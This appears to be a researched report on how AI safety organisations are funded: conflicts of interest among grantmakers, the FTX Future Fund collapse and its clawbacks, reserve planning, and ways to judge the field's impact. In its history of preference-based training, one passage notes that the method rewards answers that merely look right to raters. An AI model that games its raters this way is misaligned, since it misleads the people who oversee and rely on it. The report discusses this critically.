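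In 2017 Open Philanthropy awarded OpenAI $30 million over three years, and Open Philanthropy's Holden Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board as part of the arrangement. The funder disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The Amodeis later co-founded Anthropic, where Karnofsky now works. The disclosure let readers discount the funder's reasoning at the time, although it did not reduce the conflict of interest.

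### MIRI in the 2025 round

Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, and Soares were two of the six Main Track Recommenders in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round, in which MIRI applied for funding. According to the fund's breakdown, all but $46,000 of MIRI's $1,607,000 came from the Freedom Track.

Neither the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF)'s announcement of the results nor its instructions for 2026 mention a conflict rule for Recommenders, but SFF used one in a 2021 round. Recommenders looked through the list of applicants, declared their conflicts and voted on each one. A conflicted Recommender could answer questions about the organisation but otherwise stayed out of the discussion and could not fund it. In the forum thread *the survival and flourishing fund grant applications open*, a past participant also recalls that the process had conflict of interest policies. These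 sources do not show whether the 2021 rule still applied in 2025.

SFF does publish one narrower recusal rule. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF’s Speculation Grants Program* (2025), a Speculator's budget is topped up after each round by an amount that depends on how highly the Recommenders value the Speculator's grants. If the Speculator is also a Recommender, the software deletes that person's ratings before calculating the amount. The rule was needed in 2025, when at least five of the nine named Recommenders were also Speculators.

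SFF's conflict-of-interest rule stops people from assessing their own work, but it does not cover a Speculator who approves money for an employer. MIRI received $215,000 in Speculation Grants, and both Soares and MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, are Speculators. There are about 38 other Speculators, more than half of them anonymous, and SFF does not publish who approved which grant, so readers cannot tell whether either man approved MIRI's.

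The figures give little sign of the most obvious abuse, in which recommenders steer money to their own organisations. The Main Track gave MIRI 0.3 per cent of the $14.97 million it directed. Bourgon and Soares presumably think MIRI does valuable work, and would probably have given it more if they had been free to fund it. The rest of the panel also seems to have given MIRI low priority. The Survival and Flourishing Fund calculated that another $15 million would have added only $160,000 for projects paid through MIRI, compared with $1.21 million for METR.

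But the figures would be the same if the two men had taken part and spent their budgets elsewhere because they expected the Freedom Track to fund MIRI. SFF publishes sums by track, not by person, so the $46,000 could have come from any of the six. The Synthetic Mean Recommender's zero is no more informative. Two recusals among twelve people would lower an applicant's average by a sixth if the software counts a recused person's ratings as zero, but not if it leaves them out.

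An outsider cannot fully check the Freedom Track's $1,561,000 either, because one of its three Recommenders chose to stay anonymous and so cannot be checked for a tie to MIRI. The other two were Nell Watson and Zvi Mowshowitz, who had also served on that track in 2024, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024).

EthicsNet, which Watson co-founded, was to receive $80,000 for its Creed.Space project, and $79,000 of that came from the Freedom Track. Watson was one of three people on the track, and either of the other two could have directed the money without Watson's involvement. Readers could tell whether this happened if the sums were listed for each Recommender.

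Even under a strict recusal rule, an evaluator can still help their employer indirectly. Suppose an evaluator has $100,000 to split between MIRI and another project and expects the same diminishing returns from funding each, so gives them $50,000 each. Now suppose a MIRI officer, who is barred from funding MIRI, has already given the other project $60,000. The evaluator then gives MIRI $80,000 and the other project $20,000, so that each has $80,000 in total. The officer has followed the rule, perhaps without thinking of MIRI, but MIRI receives $30,000 more than it otherwise would have.

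A rule can also miss money that goes through a third party. MIRI was to receive half of the Eisenstat Research Program's grant as the program's fiscal sponsor. The Main Track recommended $251,000 of that grant, so about $125,000 of Main Track money would pass through MIRI, nearly three times what the track gave MIRI for its own work. MIRI has to spend the money on the Eisenstat program, but sponsors often charge a fee, so a thorough rule would cover sponsors too.

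SFF lets Recommenders publish their own ratings if they protect the identities of anonymous colleagues and the privacy of applicants. Under these existing rules, Bourgon and Soares could show whether they left MIRI's rating blank.

### Shares in AI companies

Donors' investments create a conflict that recusal can't easily solve, since a funder can hardly avoid all decisions about AI. In May 2021 Anthropic raised $124 million in its first large investment round, which Tallinn led. The other investors included Dustin Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt and the Center for Emerging Risk Research, the Swiss charity now called Macroscopic. So four of the thirteen funders in Manifund's list have some tie to that round: SFF, Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and Macroscopic. Together they expect to supply about 64 per cent of the listed money in 2026. Adding the OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake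 in OpenAI, brings the share to 77 per cent.

These percentages measure how common the ties are, but not how large the investors' present stakes are. Some may have sold, and Moskovitz and Cari Tuna reportedly moved Anthropic shares worth about $500 million into a non-profit vehicle in 2025. Shareholders also do not always gain from the grants. Tallinn funds MIRI's campaign to halt frontier AI, which is hard to explain as self-interest because a halt would badly damage Anthropic's value.

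Conflicts of interest are a greater danger in less dramatic choices. Someone with Anthropic shares might find it easier to fund criticism of OpenAI, or to favour safety rules that Anthropic already meets and its rivals don't. FLI's company ratings are an obvious place to look for this kind of bias. Anthropic came first in July 2025, with a C+. FLI's co-founder Tallinn had invested in Anthropic, and another co-founder, Victoria Krakovna, works for Google DeepMind, which FLI also grades. To address such conflicts, FLI has a panel of outside experts set the grades and publishes the evidence they used. Russell was on that panel, so it wasn't entirely independent of FLI, but readers can check the evidence for themselves.

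The OpenAI Foundation has the most direct conflict. OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba runs the foundation's AI resilience team, whose work includes the safety of AI models. If a grantee found a serious fault in OpenAI's models, the foundation's own assets could lose value. Until the foundation publishes a list of the team's grants, outsiders cannot judge whether it supports people likely to find such faults.

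### Staff and company money

People also carry loyalties from job to job. Luke Muehlhauser, who leads Coefficient's governance team, sat on Anthropic's board until May 2024, while his team funded research on how governments should regulate companies like Anthropic. Michael Belinsky led the AI safety programme at Schmidt Sciences until July 2026, when he left for the OpenAI Foundation. When staff move between funders, applicants who seek a second opinion may be assessed by the same person again.

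Former employees of AI companies may still own shares, which can affect what they are willing to say. In May 2024 journalists revealed that OpenAI's exit agreements let it cancel the vested equity of departing staff who refused to promise never to criticise it. OpenAI apologised and dropped the terms. A research group that hires from AI companies should therefore ask candidates about any agreements they have signed with former employers, as well as any shares they own.

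A whole organisation faces the same problem when it takes money from a company it studies. The best-known case is Epoch AI's FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI models. Epoch did not disclose that OpenAI had paid for it until December 2024, at about the time OpenAI announced a record score on the test. OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions, and some of the mathematicians who wrote them had not known who was paying. Epoch said that OpenAI had agreed not to train its models on the problems. It also admitted that it should have insisted on the right to tell contributors about the funding earlier. The score may have been honest, but Epoch's handling of the arrangement made it much harder for anyone to be sure.

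One protection is to put an independent manager between the company and the researcher. The Frontier Model Forum's safety fund started this way, with the Meridian Institute as the independent manager. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI supported the fund alongside Tallinn and several foundations. But Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Forum, the companies' own association, then took over the fund. METR avoids some of the problem by taking no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access to models and computing credits.

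### Giving up the shares or the money

Coefficient Giving's latest remedy is to give away its shares in the for-profit AI and biosecurity companies it invests in. Manifund reports that Coefficient explained in October 2026 that by default neither it nor Good Ventures keeps a stake in these companies. The shares go to the Against Malaria Foundation, which buys mosquito nets, so Coefficient can fund AI policy without profiting from that policy's effects on the companies. According to the foundation, Coefficient expects to invest hundreds of millions of dollars this way by the end of 2027, though nobody knows what the shares will be worth.

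This removes the financial motive for the new investments, but other motives remain. Coefficient has supported the malaria charity for years and would be glad to see the charity's shares rise, and Coefficient's staff will want the companies they chose to succeed. The policy is only a default, and a donor's personal holdings or an employee's family ties need separate rules.

The Astralis Foundation instead refuses money from major AI companies and their employees, from governments, and from political parties active in AI policy. It pools gifts from more than a dozen donors, none of whom dominates. This policy is easy to explain to a sceptical minister, which matters because Astralis works on international cooperation. However, it rules out gifts from AI company staff, who may become the field's largest new source of money. The rule is also rather arbitrary, since it bars gifts from a company's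 engineers but not from outside investors, who may have far more at stake in the same company.

Some people give up one of the roles, which is clear and quick but does not undo friendships or past decisions. Jason Matheny, who heads the research organisation RAND, left the trust that appoints some of Anthropic's directors in December 2023 to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work. Christiano left the same trust in April 2024 to join the US government's AI Safety Institute.

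Waiving a fee is a much weaker remedy. The Long-Term Future Fund, which closed in 2026, put about $2 million into the first round of Lightcone Commons, where some of the fund's own managers were evaluators. Lightcone waived its usual 5 per cent fee, or about $100,000, to avoid the appearance of a conflict, but this did not address the more important question of who would get the $2 million. In his launch post, *Lightcone Commons*, Habryka promises "no vetoes or constraints" on recommendations, so each funder has to spot and reject any that involve a conflict of interest.

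### Fellows in government

Journalists and politicians have made the broader charge that funders place staff and ideas inside government. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding technology specialists, through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, to work in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Some worked for legislators who were preparing AI rules. Critics told Politico that the programme drew attention from present harms, such as biased software, to speculative catastrophes. They also worried that strict licensing would protect the leading companies, to which Open Philanthropy had personal and financial ties.

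Horizon replied that it is non-partisan, takes no positions on policy and does not direct its fellows' work. The host offices choose whom to take, and the fellows answer to them. Open Philanthropy said that it did not select or place the fellows.

A second report that December was about RAND, which had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year and had helped draft parts of President Biden's executive order on AI. RAND said that officials had asked for its expertise and that funders don't determine its conclusions. Leaders of both parties on the House science committee also questioned the government's plans to fund AI safety research at RAND and complained that the process lacked transparency. RAND's centre for technology and security policy later received $1.02 million in SFF's 2025 round.

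The charge became more partisan in 2025. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of frightening officials into regulation that would benefit it, and pointed to the former Biden officials it had hired.

Horizon's reply answers the claim that a funder gives the fellows orders, a claim nobody has produced good evidence for. It is less convincing about influence in general, because a funder doesn't need to instruct anyone if it pays for a programme that recruits and trains people who already find its concerns plausible. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and others have used the same route, helping to pay for AI fellows in Congress through the American Association for the Advancement of Science, a scientific society that has placed fellows there since the 1970s. The society also said that its sponsors had no part in choosing the fellows. In both cases the public would be better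 served if each fellow's office disclosed who paid the fellow's salary and kept the fellow away from decisions about the funder's grantees.

### Can a small field do without its insiders?

The best defence of this overlap is that outsiders would often choose worse. Few people can tell a promising alignment proposal from a hopeless one, and most of them work or have worked for an applicant, or are friends with someone who does. Open Philanthropy acknowledges in a summary of its conflict policy that the same connections can help its staff and create conflicts. When the managers of the Long-Term Future Fund drafted their own policy, they worried that if the member who knew a project best had to withdraw, the others would have to either take that person's word or pass up some of the best grants.

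One critic replied that applicants shouldn't lose money because of a manager's private life, and that the fund had to find a way to avoid both problems. Another asked what would happen if several managers withdrew at once.

Whether enough evaluators remain after recusals depends mostly on the size of the panel. Suppose each evaluator has a disqualifying tie to 30 per cent of applicants, and the ties are independent of one another. On a panel of three, like SFF's Freedom Track, there is a 22 per cent chance that at most one person is free to judge a given application. On a panel of twelve, the chance is about 1 in 65,000. In practice, ties cluster because friends often have other friends in common, so a panel of twelve people from the same circle gives less protection than this calculation suggests. The obvious answer is to recruit evaluators more widely.

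Funders can also separate advice from decisions. The Science for Progress Initiative's *SfPI Conflict of Interest Policy*, which comes from outside the field, distinguishes board members, who vote, from advisers, who send written reviews. It automatically treats anyone who applies for money as conflicted. An AI safety funder could let MIRI's president explain a technical field in writing and let other people decide how much money to give. SFC's advisory panel partly follows this approach, since its member organisations only give opinions. But SFC shows each organisation's answers only to its own staff and the funders, so an applicant whom a rival has criticised never gets the chance to reply.

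Conflicts of interest cannot be eliminated entirely, however. One independent reviewer had assessed the field's research every year since 2016 and used to criticise others for being lax about conflicts. In 2021 he told readers to assume that he might have a conflict of interest with every organisation he covered. He could not list all the conflicts because of another ethical duty. His warning let readers allow for possible bias, which most grant announcements do not.

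### A checklist for readers

| Ask about | A weak answer | A better answer |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | The funder manages conflicts internally | It names its evaluators and lists their jobs, board seats, recent employers and shares in AI companies |
| Recusal | Evaluators decide for themselves | A written rule covers employers, sponsored projects and close relationships, and the funder records who sat out which decision |
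| Outside evaluators | Everyone comes from groups that apply | Some have never had a grant from the funder and don't expect one |
| Published reasons | Only the sum | The sum from each evaluator, a few sentences of reasons, and any dissent |

SFF does better than most funders on some of these points. In 2025 it named nine of its twelve Recommenders, broke every sum down by track, and let Recommenders publicly disown a grant. At least two did so for the biotechnology company Ovelle Bio, and at least one for Zig Zag Technology. SFF does worse at explaining its decisions. It gives feedback only to groups it recommends for funding (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2026), so unsuccessful applicants, who are most likely to suspect favouritism, get none.

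## Preparing for the loss of a funder

A charity can win a grant and still never receive the money. FHI's trouble with its host university built up over years, but groups that relied on the FTX Future Fund lost their funder within days in November 2022. Some then had to give back money they had received.

### The FTX Future Fund

Sam Bankman-Fried and his colleagues at the cryptocurrency exchange FTX launched the fund in February 2022. They planned to give at least $100 million in the first year and possibly as much as $1 billion. By June the fund had made 262 grants and investments worth $132 million, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute's (2023) summary of Reuters reporting. Fortune (2022) put the total at $160 million by September. SFF, by comparison, gave $33 million in all of 2023.

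Much of the Future Fund's money went to other causes, such as vaccines. *How FTX's Collapse Impacts AI* reports $30 million earmarked for AI safety, including $1.5 million for Cornell University and $1.25 million for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), where METR began. FTX executives also invested $500 million in Anthropic.

FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November. The fund's staff announced their resignation the same day and warned that the fund would probably be unable to pay many of the grants it had promised. The Deep Dive's *Future Fund Beneficiaries Still Scrambling Months After FTX Collapse* mentions a doctoral student at Cambridge who dropped out because his money never came.

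### Clawbacks

When an American company goes bankrupt, the managers of its estate can demand some of its past payments back so that its creditors share the loss more evenly. These demands, called clawbacks, can cover certain payments made in the 90 days before the bankruptcy filing and gifts made in the two years before it. The estate can recover a gift even from a charity that did nothing wrong, if the company was insolvent when it paid and got nothing of comparable value in return. Donors normally get nothing of comparable value.

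FTX had made more than 1,200 donations. The estate's lawyers went after the largest first and decided the smallest were not worth the cost of pursuing. *FTX Examiner Report*, a 2024 post by Molly from Open Philanthropy's legal team, quotes a court-appointed examiner who found that the estate had collected about $70 million from over 50 non-profits without going to court. Molly also knew of many people with grants under $50,000 who had received demand letters.

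| Recipient | Money from FTX | What it repaid |
|---|---|---|
| Effective Ventures | $26.8 million in 2022 | All of it |
| GiveWell, through the New Venture Fund | $1.5 million | $625,000 from GiveWell; the New Venture Fund was to repay a similar share |
| ARC | $1.25 million | All of it, less legal and administrative costs |
| BERI | $100,000 | All of it |

Effective Ventures was the fiscal sponsor of the Centre for Effective Altruism, 80,000 Hours and several other projects. Its American arm had also received about $2.7 million from FTX in 2018 and 2019. The estate in effect gave up its claim to that older money, which was harder to recover, in return for all the money from 2022. GiveWell had already passed its FTX money on to health charities. It agreed to repay half the grant, less costs, and used its own unrestricted funds so that the estate would not pursue those charities. Lightcone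 had not reached a settlement when the estate sued it over six payments made between March and October 2022.

BERI described its repayment as the outcome of settlement proceedings. It posted the news on the Effective Altruism Forum because many readers had also received FTX money and might face similar claims. BERI made no moral argument for repaying in the notice, though people on the forum had debated one soon after FTX collapsed. One contributor to a discussion of BERI's grant would have returned the money if FTX had made it immorally, even if that meant cancelling projects, but did not know where to draw the line. The decision cost BERI relatively little, since $100,000 was about five days of its spending at the 2024 rate.

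The deadline for new lawsuits passed in November 2024, two years after the bankruptcy filing. A demand letter did not extend it, as Molly explained in *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired*. Once the deadline had passed, a grantee was probably safe unless the estate had already sued or the grantee had signed an agreement to extend it. Grantees outside the United States could be less sure. One in New Zealand pointed out that the limit there is six years, though the estate seemed unlikely to hire New Zealand lawyers over a small grant.

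### Should grantees have repaid anyway?

*Funding from FTX* (2022), by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), argued that ARC's grant belonged morally, if not legally, to FTX's customers or creditors. ARC called its decision straightforward because it hadn't spent most of the money and other supporters were happy to fill the gap. It thought the decision was harder for groups that had already spent their grants on projects they would not otherwise have started. *The case for actively assisting FTX clawbacks* argued more firmly that spending money that could still go back to its owners was plainly wrong.

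ARC set the money aside but said it might reconsider if customers unexpectedly got everything back. According to Fortune's *FTX customers will get their money back and more* (2024), most could expect about 118 per cent of their claims. But the estate valued those claims at November 2022 prices, and cryptocurrency had risen a lot since then, so many customers still ended up with less than if FTX had kept their coins. Other customers had sold their claims to hedge funds and other investors, at first for about a tenth of face value. If a charity returned money in 2024, some of it might therefore go to those investors instead of the people FTX had robbed. ARC still repaid its grant that year.

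Another argument for repaying doesn't depend on who gets the money. In *FTX, Golden Geese, and the Widow's Mite*, the recipient of a $33,000 grant argues that tolerating theft for a good cause damages the trust that makes large-scale philanthropy possible. The writer still had about a fifth of the grant and tried to return it after the legal risk had passed, but got no reply from the estate and planned to give what was left to a food charity.

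### How long the money lasts

The usual measure of a charity's safety is its runway, the time it can operate on its reserves and secured income. Runway equals the reserves divided by the yearly gap between spending and remaining income.

Suppose a charity spends $2 million a year, has $1.5 million in reserve and loses the funder that gave 70 per cent of its budget. Its other donors still give $600,000 a year, so the gap is $1.4 million a year and the reserve lasts about 13 months. If the charity must also return $500,000 to a bankrupt donor's estate, the reserve falls to $1 million and lasts less than nine months.

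Thirteen months may not be long enough to replace a funder. Applications for SFF's 2026 main round closed on 22 April, and the results came on 30 September. If the charity lost its funder in May and SFF kept to the same dates the following year, the charity would wait at least 16 months for a result. It could ask for a Speculation Grant in the meantime, but those are usually much smaller than $1.4 million.

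Cutting costs early makes the reserves last much longer. If the charity reduces its spending to $1.4 million a year after three months, it will have used $350,000 of its reserves by then. This 30 per cent cut in spending reduces the annual gap between income and spending by 43 per cent, to $800,000, which the remaining $1.15 million can cover for another 17 months. The charity therefore lasts about 20 months in total, or somewhat less once it has paid departing staff.

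This calculation assumes that the charity may spend its reserves on anything. A director should leave out money that donors have restricted to a particular project, because the charity can't use it for general costs such as rent.

### Funders that fade away

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) declined over about two years and closed in August 2026. From 2017 it made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million in total, according to EA Funds, its parent programme at the Centre for Effective Altruism. Many were first grants to individuals and new projects. In the years up to 2024 it gave about $5–6 million a year in 100 to 200 grants, according to Manifund, but in 2025 it made only 20 grants worth $1.2 million.

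The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) still held about $3.7 million when it decided to close, three times what it had given away in 2025. Its outgoing lead, Caleb Parikh, explained the decision in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*. He wrote that few others had funded AI safety when LTFF began but several now did, and that he and his colleagues thought they could achieve more elsewhere. Oliver Habryka, for instance, had just started Lightcone Commons.

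Parikh also complained that some of the grants that most excited him, which went to individuals, companies or work close to policy, created legal and reputational risks for the Centre for Effective Altruism. To meet the centre's needs, he gradually narrowed the range of grants he would consider. He thought this was a reasonable trade-off for the centre, but he didn't want to make it himself.

His remaining reason is more debatable. He thought the field needed people who notice neglected ideas and act on them quickly more than it needed extra hours from evaluators. In his view, full-time grantmakers rarely develop this judgement because they spend too little time building organisations or doing technical work, so LTFF had relied on people with other jobs. EA Funds took the opposite view when it set up LTFF's successor, the Transformative AI Fund, with a full-time head, Lowe Lundin. LTFF's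 last two years support EA Funds on one point, since part-time managers with other priorities may stop making grants, but those years don't show whether full-time or part-time managers make better grants.

Parikh and his colleagues closed LTFF instead of handing over its name because they thought its reputation belonged to particular people. About $2.8 million was to go to existing applicants and longtermist projects, mostly through Lightcone Commons, and about $0.9 million to the new Transformative AI Fund. The new fund's grants will typically be below $150,000, but it had not published any grants by 1 November 2026.

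LTFF's grantees could have seen signs of trouble in its public database well before the closure, even though the database runs some months late. FLI, which has paused its doctoral fellowship, would have given them less warning. The Frontier Model Forum's fund, which seems to be winding down, will spend its remaining money on "narrowly-scoped research projects". Some announced funding never arrives. The Navigation Fund, the foundation of the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, once announced $20 million a year for AI safety, but Manifund found no sign that this had materialised, and the foundation's website no longer mentions it.

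### How one withdrawal spreads

When a funder leaves, its grantees' other funders must either pay more or let a project they have already supported fail. Under Lightcone Commons' cost-sharing rule, a funder with $1 million to give pays $100,000 towards a $400,000 project that it shares with a $3 million funder. If the larger funder withdraws, the smaller one must pay the full $400,000, or 40 per cent of its budget, to save the project.

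Matching conditions can make the loss bigger. When Lightcone Commons launched, Jaan Tallinn offered $10 million on condition that other funders gave $10 million. The others on the tentative list were expected to give about $14.3 million, including about $5 million from Dustin Moskovitz. Without Moskovitz, they would have given about $9.3 million, too little to meet the condition. If Tallinn had applied it strictly, the loss of one $5 million gift would have cost the round $15 million. In the end, the round attracted far more money than that.

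A fiscal sponsor can spread a loss to projects that had nothing to do with the funder. Effective Ventures' projects all belonged to two charities, so a claim against either charity threatened every project inside it. Effective Ventures paid the settlement only with money that had come from FTX or that other donors had agreed to put towards it. It then announced that it would spin off its projects as independent organisations over one or two years, according to its *EV updates*. The new organisations will be safer from one another's problems, but each must pay for its own administration.

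The sponsor also gave some protection to the groups that received money through it. According to a comment under *Habryka's Quick takes*, the estate's lawyers told the court that it would have been uneconomical to sue the many smaller groups to which Effective Ventures had passed FTX money.

Funders also rely on one another's judgement. Giving What We Can ran a fund that depended partly on LTFF and on Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund, which is also closing. In *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*, Giving What We Can's staff explain that their evaluation of LTFF is too weak a guide to a successor with a new team and a different scope. They approached eight other funds, hoping to evaluate several in 2026, but could not complete as many evaluations as planned.

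It is risky for an organisation to assume that other funders will replace the money it loses. ARC was right that its other supporters would replace its FTX money, but they could not have done the same for every FTX grantee at once. Many of those grantees turned to Open Philanthropy, which paused most new longtermist commitments in November 2022 and warned that it would have to raise its standards for funding.

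### What protection costs

MIRI is a good example of how reserves can help a charity change direction. Open Philanthropy gave it $7.7 million in 2020, and two cryptocurrency donors gave it about $19.6 million in 2021. MIRI did not hold a formal fundraiser again until December 2025, its first in six years, when it asked for $6 million. In the meantime it moved from research to campaigning. A charity that had to justify its plans to a funder every year would have found this change much harder to make.

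But money held in reserve does nothing to reduce the danger it was given to address, and MIRI's researchers thought that danger might be only about a decade away. For the charity in the earlier example, six more months of reserves would mean leaving another $1 million unspent. Large reserves can also discourage donors, because evaluators tend to value an extra dollar less when a group already has plenty of money.

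MIRI's income is still very uneven. Of the $1.6 million that SFF's evaluators recommended for it in 2025, about $1.4 million depended on gifts from other donors. Large gifts in early 2026 roughly tripled its reserves. MIRI is much safer for now, but it still depends on a few rich people giving again before the money runs out. A reserve from a new fortune may also be less secure than it looks. If MIRI's anonymous donor had gone bankrupt in 2022, the creditors could have tried to recover the 2021 gift.

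Multi-year grants let a charity plan ahead while holding less cash. The GTR AI Safety Fund, for instance, has €50 million to give over three to seven years and supports multi-year work. However, a charity can lose the unpaid part of a grant if the funder collapses or changes its mind. ProPublica (2022), the American news organisation, had a three-year, $5 million grant from the Bankman-Fried family's foundation, but had received only $1.6 million when FTX collapsed, and agreed to return that. A grant paid in full at the start protects the charity if the funder changes its mind, but leaves it with more to lose in a clawback.

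Having several funders protects the charity in the example more than any realistic increase in reserves. If five donors each gave a fifth of its $2 million budget and one left, the gap would be $400,000 a year and the same $1.5 million in reserves would last 45 months instead of 13. The charity would have to write five sets of applications and reports, which might take up much of somebody's job. The donors also have to be independent of each other. If two of them followed the same adviser and left together, the reserves would last only about 22 months.

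Matching pledges can help a charity find more donors, but until it has them, they make losing an existing donor more damaging. If a funder gives a group three dollars for each dollar it raises elsewhere, losing a $100,000 donor can cost the group $400,000.

The cheapest way for a charity to protect itself is to make fewer long-term commitments. It can hire people on short contracts, rent by the month and start new projects only when the money has arrived. BERI's six-month contract for an assistant in Princeton was one example. Short contracts move the risk from the charity to its staff, and experienced people with other offers may not accept it.

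## Judging what the network achieves

A charity that hands out mosquito nets can compare malaria cases where it works with cases elsewhere. Nobody can make that kind of comparison for human extinction. Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, puts the chance that AI will cause human extinction at 10 per cent or more, according to Arab48's *باحثون يحذرون من سباق الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026), a news report on warnings from current and former staff of AI companies. Suppose the true figure is 10 per cent and one group's work cuts it to 9. That would be an enormous achievement, but humanity would very probably survive with or without it, so nobody could tell from the outcome whether the group had made any difference.

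Funders therefore count other things, such as papers and trained people, and hope that these go together with lower risk.

### What can be counted

Papers are the easiest output to count, but a count can miss what a paper is for. In 2021 Michael Cohen of FHI and two co-authors described an AI system that imitates a teacher and asks for help when it is unsure. A forum post explained that the work was about "mesa-optimisers", systems that develop goals of their own during training. The paper never uses the word, possibly to satisfy academic reviewers, so a keyword search for papers on that danger would have missed it. A count also leaves out MIRI's private research.

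Citations are useful evidence that other researchers noticed a paper, but not that the research made anything safer. Some citations to well-known safety papers come from weak papers that propose, more or less, having a machine learn ethics from data.

Training programmes can at least track their graduates' careers. Research fellowships in AI safety expect to graduate 2,000–2,500 people in 2026, and MATS reports that 80 per cent of those who took part before 2025 went on to work in the field. But many fellowships accept fewer than 3 per cent of applicants, and some of those chosen might have entered the field anyway. A better test would compare the last few applicants a programme accepted with the first few it rejected. Luck decides which of these people get in for the most part, so a difference in their later careers would be mostly due to the programme.

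Open Philanthropy's fellowships for doctoral students in AI looked less successful on this kind of count. An outside reviewer skimmed the later publications of the 2018 and 2019 classes. Over half the fellows seemed to have published nothing relevant to AI safety between 2019 and 2021, and only two had co-authored a paper he considered highly relevant. Open Philanthropy replied that the fellowships were partly meant to build a community, so the low count doesn't show whether they failed.

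Influence on policy is even harder to measure. Belfield credits AI researchers and their allies with contributing to more than 30 national and international AI strategies by 2020. His best example is a group of 52 experts who advised the European Commission. Margrethe Vestager, then a commissioner, strongly indicated that the European Union would base its AI regulation on the group's work. Jaan Tallinn was a member. The others came from universities, companies and campaign groups, and many had quite different concerns. Nobody can say which parts of the advice would have been different without him.

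### One idea, from 2011 to ChatGPT

Methods that AI companies adopt are easier to trace, because researchers publish them and cite their predecessors. The best-known example is training on people's ratings, which turned language models into useful assistants. The network's counterfactual impact on this method depends on when, and in what form, it would have been developed if the early institutes had never existed.

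In 2011 Daniel Dewey, then at the Singularity Institute, published "Learning What to Value". He argued that a very capable machine built to collect rewards would often work against people, because collecting rewards isn't what people want from it. As an alternative, he defined but did not build a machine that starts out uncertain about what is valuable and learns it from evidence. Dewey then moved to FHI, where Nick Bostrom discussed the idea at length in *Superintelligence*. In 2015 Dewey helped FLI run a competition that gave a grant to Paul Christiano, then a doctoral student at Berkeley.

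Two years later Christiano, Dario Amodei and four colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences". In its method, a person watches two short clips of a machine's behaviour and picks the better one. A program learns to predict these choices, and the machine learns to behave in ways the program scores highly. About 900 comparisons taught a simulated robot to do a backflip. In a 2022 paper OpenAI reported that its raters preferred the answers of a language model trained with this method to those of GPT-3, which was over a hundred times larger. ChatGPT, released that November, used the method too. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025), a review of the research literature, lists OpenAI's paper among the most influential work on keeping AI systems under control.

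There is good evidence that the early institutes supplied the motive for the 2017 paper. It cites *Superintelligence* on the danger of machines whose objectives differ from people's values, and one of its authors, Jan Leike, had worked at FHI. The evidence that the institutes also supplied the method is weak. The algorithm closely follows earlier work by a French group under Riad Akrour, which had no connection with the institutes, and two computer scientists in Texas had been training machines on human feedback since 2008.

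Some company would probably have applied the method to language models eventually, because it makes a much better product. If so, the institutes' contribution was to make this happen sooner, perhaps by a few years, though nobody knows by how much.

It is also unclear whether having the method earlier reduced the risk. Developers can use it to train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but it also rewards answers that merely look right to the person rating them. The method helped start the commercial race that many in the network now want to slow, so an institute that claims credit for it must also accept some of the blame for the race.

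### Comparing the charities

The independent reviewer who warned readers in 2021 about his own conflicts of interest made the most persistent attempt to compare these organisations. He had a background in institutional investment, and he modelled the yearly reviews he posted on the Effective Altruism Forum partly after the work of a securities analyst.

He read what each organisation had published over twelve months and weighed it against the organisation's budget. He also estimated how long each one's reserves would last, to see how urgently it needed money. BERI, for instance, had about 1.2 years of reserves at the end of 2021. He was generally sceptical of charities that wanted much more than 18 months. He gave no scores, but at the end he named the charity he was giving his own money to, using a simple letter code so that readers could make up their own minds first.

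In 2021 he also asked each organisation which other one it would most like to see funded, since its staff knew the field better than he did. The Long-Term Future Fund won easily. He gave his own money to the fund, with BERI as the probable runner-up. The fund's later decline doesn't show that he was wrong, because a donation in 2021 paid for research over the next year or two.

His criteria suited some organisations much better than others. He concentrated on technical papers because he thought progress depended on persuading AI researchers, and he suspected that campaigning among the general public did more harm than good. A donor who likes MIRI's present strategy would learn from such a review only that the reviewer disagreed with it. He also gave little credit to essays on strategy. He admitted that, as a non-expert, he found these easier to judge than the mathematics he valued more, and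 he did not generally check the proofs.

Missing information caused other difficulties. CHAI's members published so much that he could only sample their work, while he could fully cover an organisation with a single report. FHI couldn't share its finances because Oxford had stopped it from raising money. He also found that more of the best work was happening inside AI companies, which didn't need donations.

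Any successor would also have conflicts of interest because, as he noted, nearly everyone qualified to assess the field had taken money from Open Philanthropy or might want to. A foundation with no stake in AI could pay a small team of statisticians and computer scientists to assess it. The team wouldn't depend on the goodwill of the people it assessed, though it would need time to learn the subject.

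### How many people work on this

The latest estimate, from September 2025, is that about 1,100 people work full-time on AI safety, about 600 of them on technical research and 500 on governance, policy and advocacy. The same researcher had counted 400 in 2022. He listed every organisation he could find, using web searches and an AI research tool, then visited each website and estimated how many staff worked on safety.

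He undercounted some groups and overcounted others. He gave CHAI 10 technical staff, but one of its members thought 18 was closer. He gave MIRI 5 people and CSER 3, while their websites listed 26 and 14, though not everyone at CSER works on AI. He probably missed many Chinese groups and academics who do relevant research without calling it safety. He also counted all 25 people at a Cambridge centre, where a colleague thought perhaps a quarter fitted the description, and listed Apart Research twice.

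The total of 1,100 also includes many outside the charities. The UK's AI Security Institute and the European AI Office account for 125. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic account for another 105, though this figure may be much too low.

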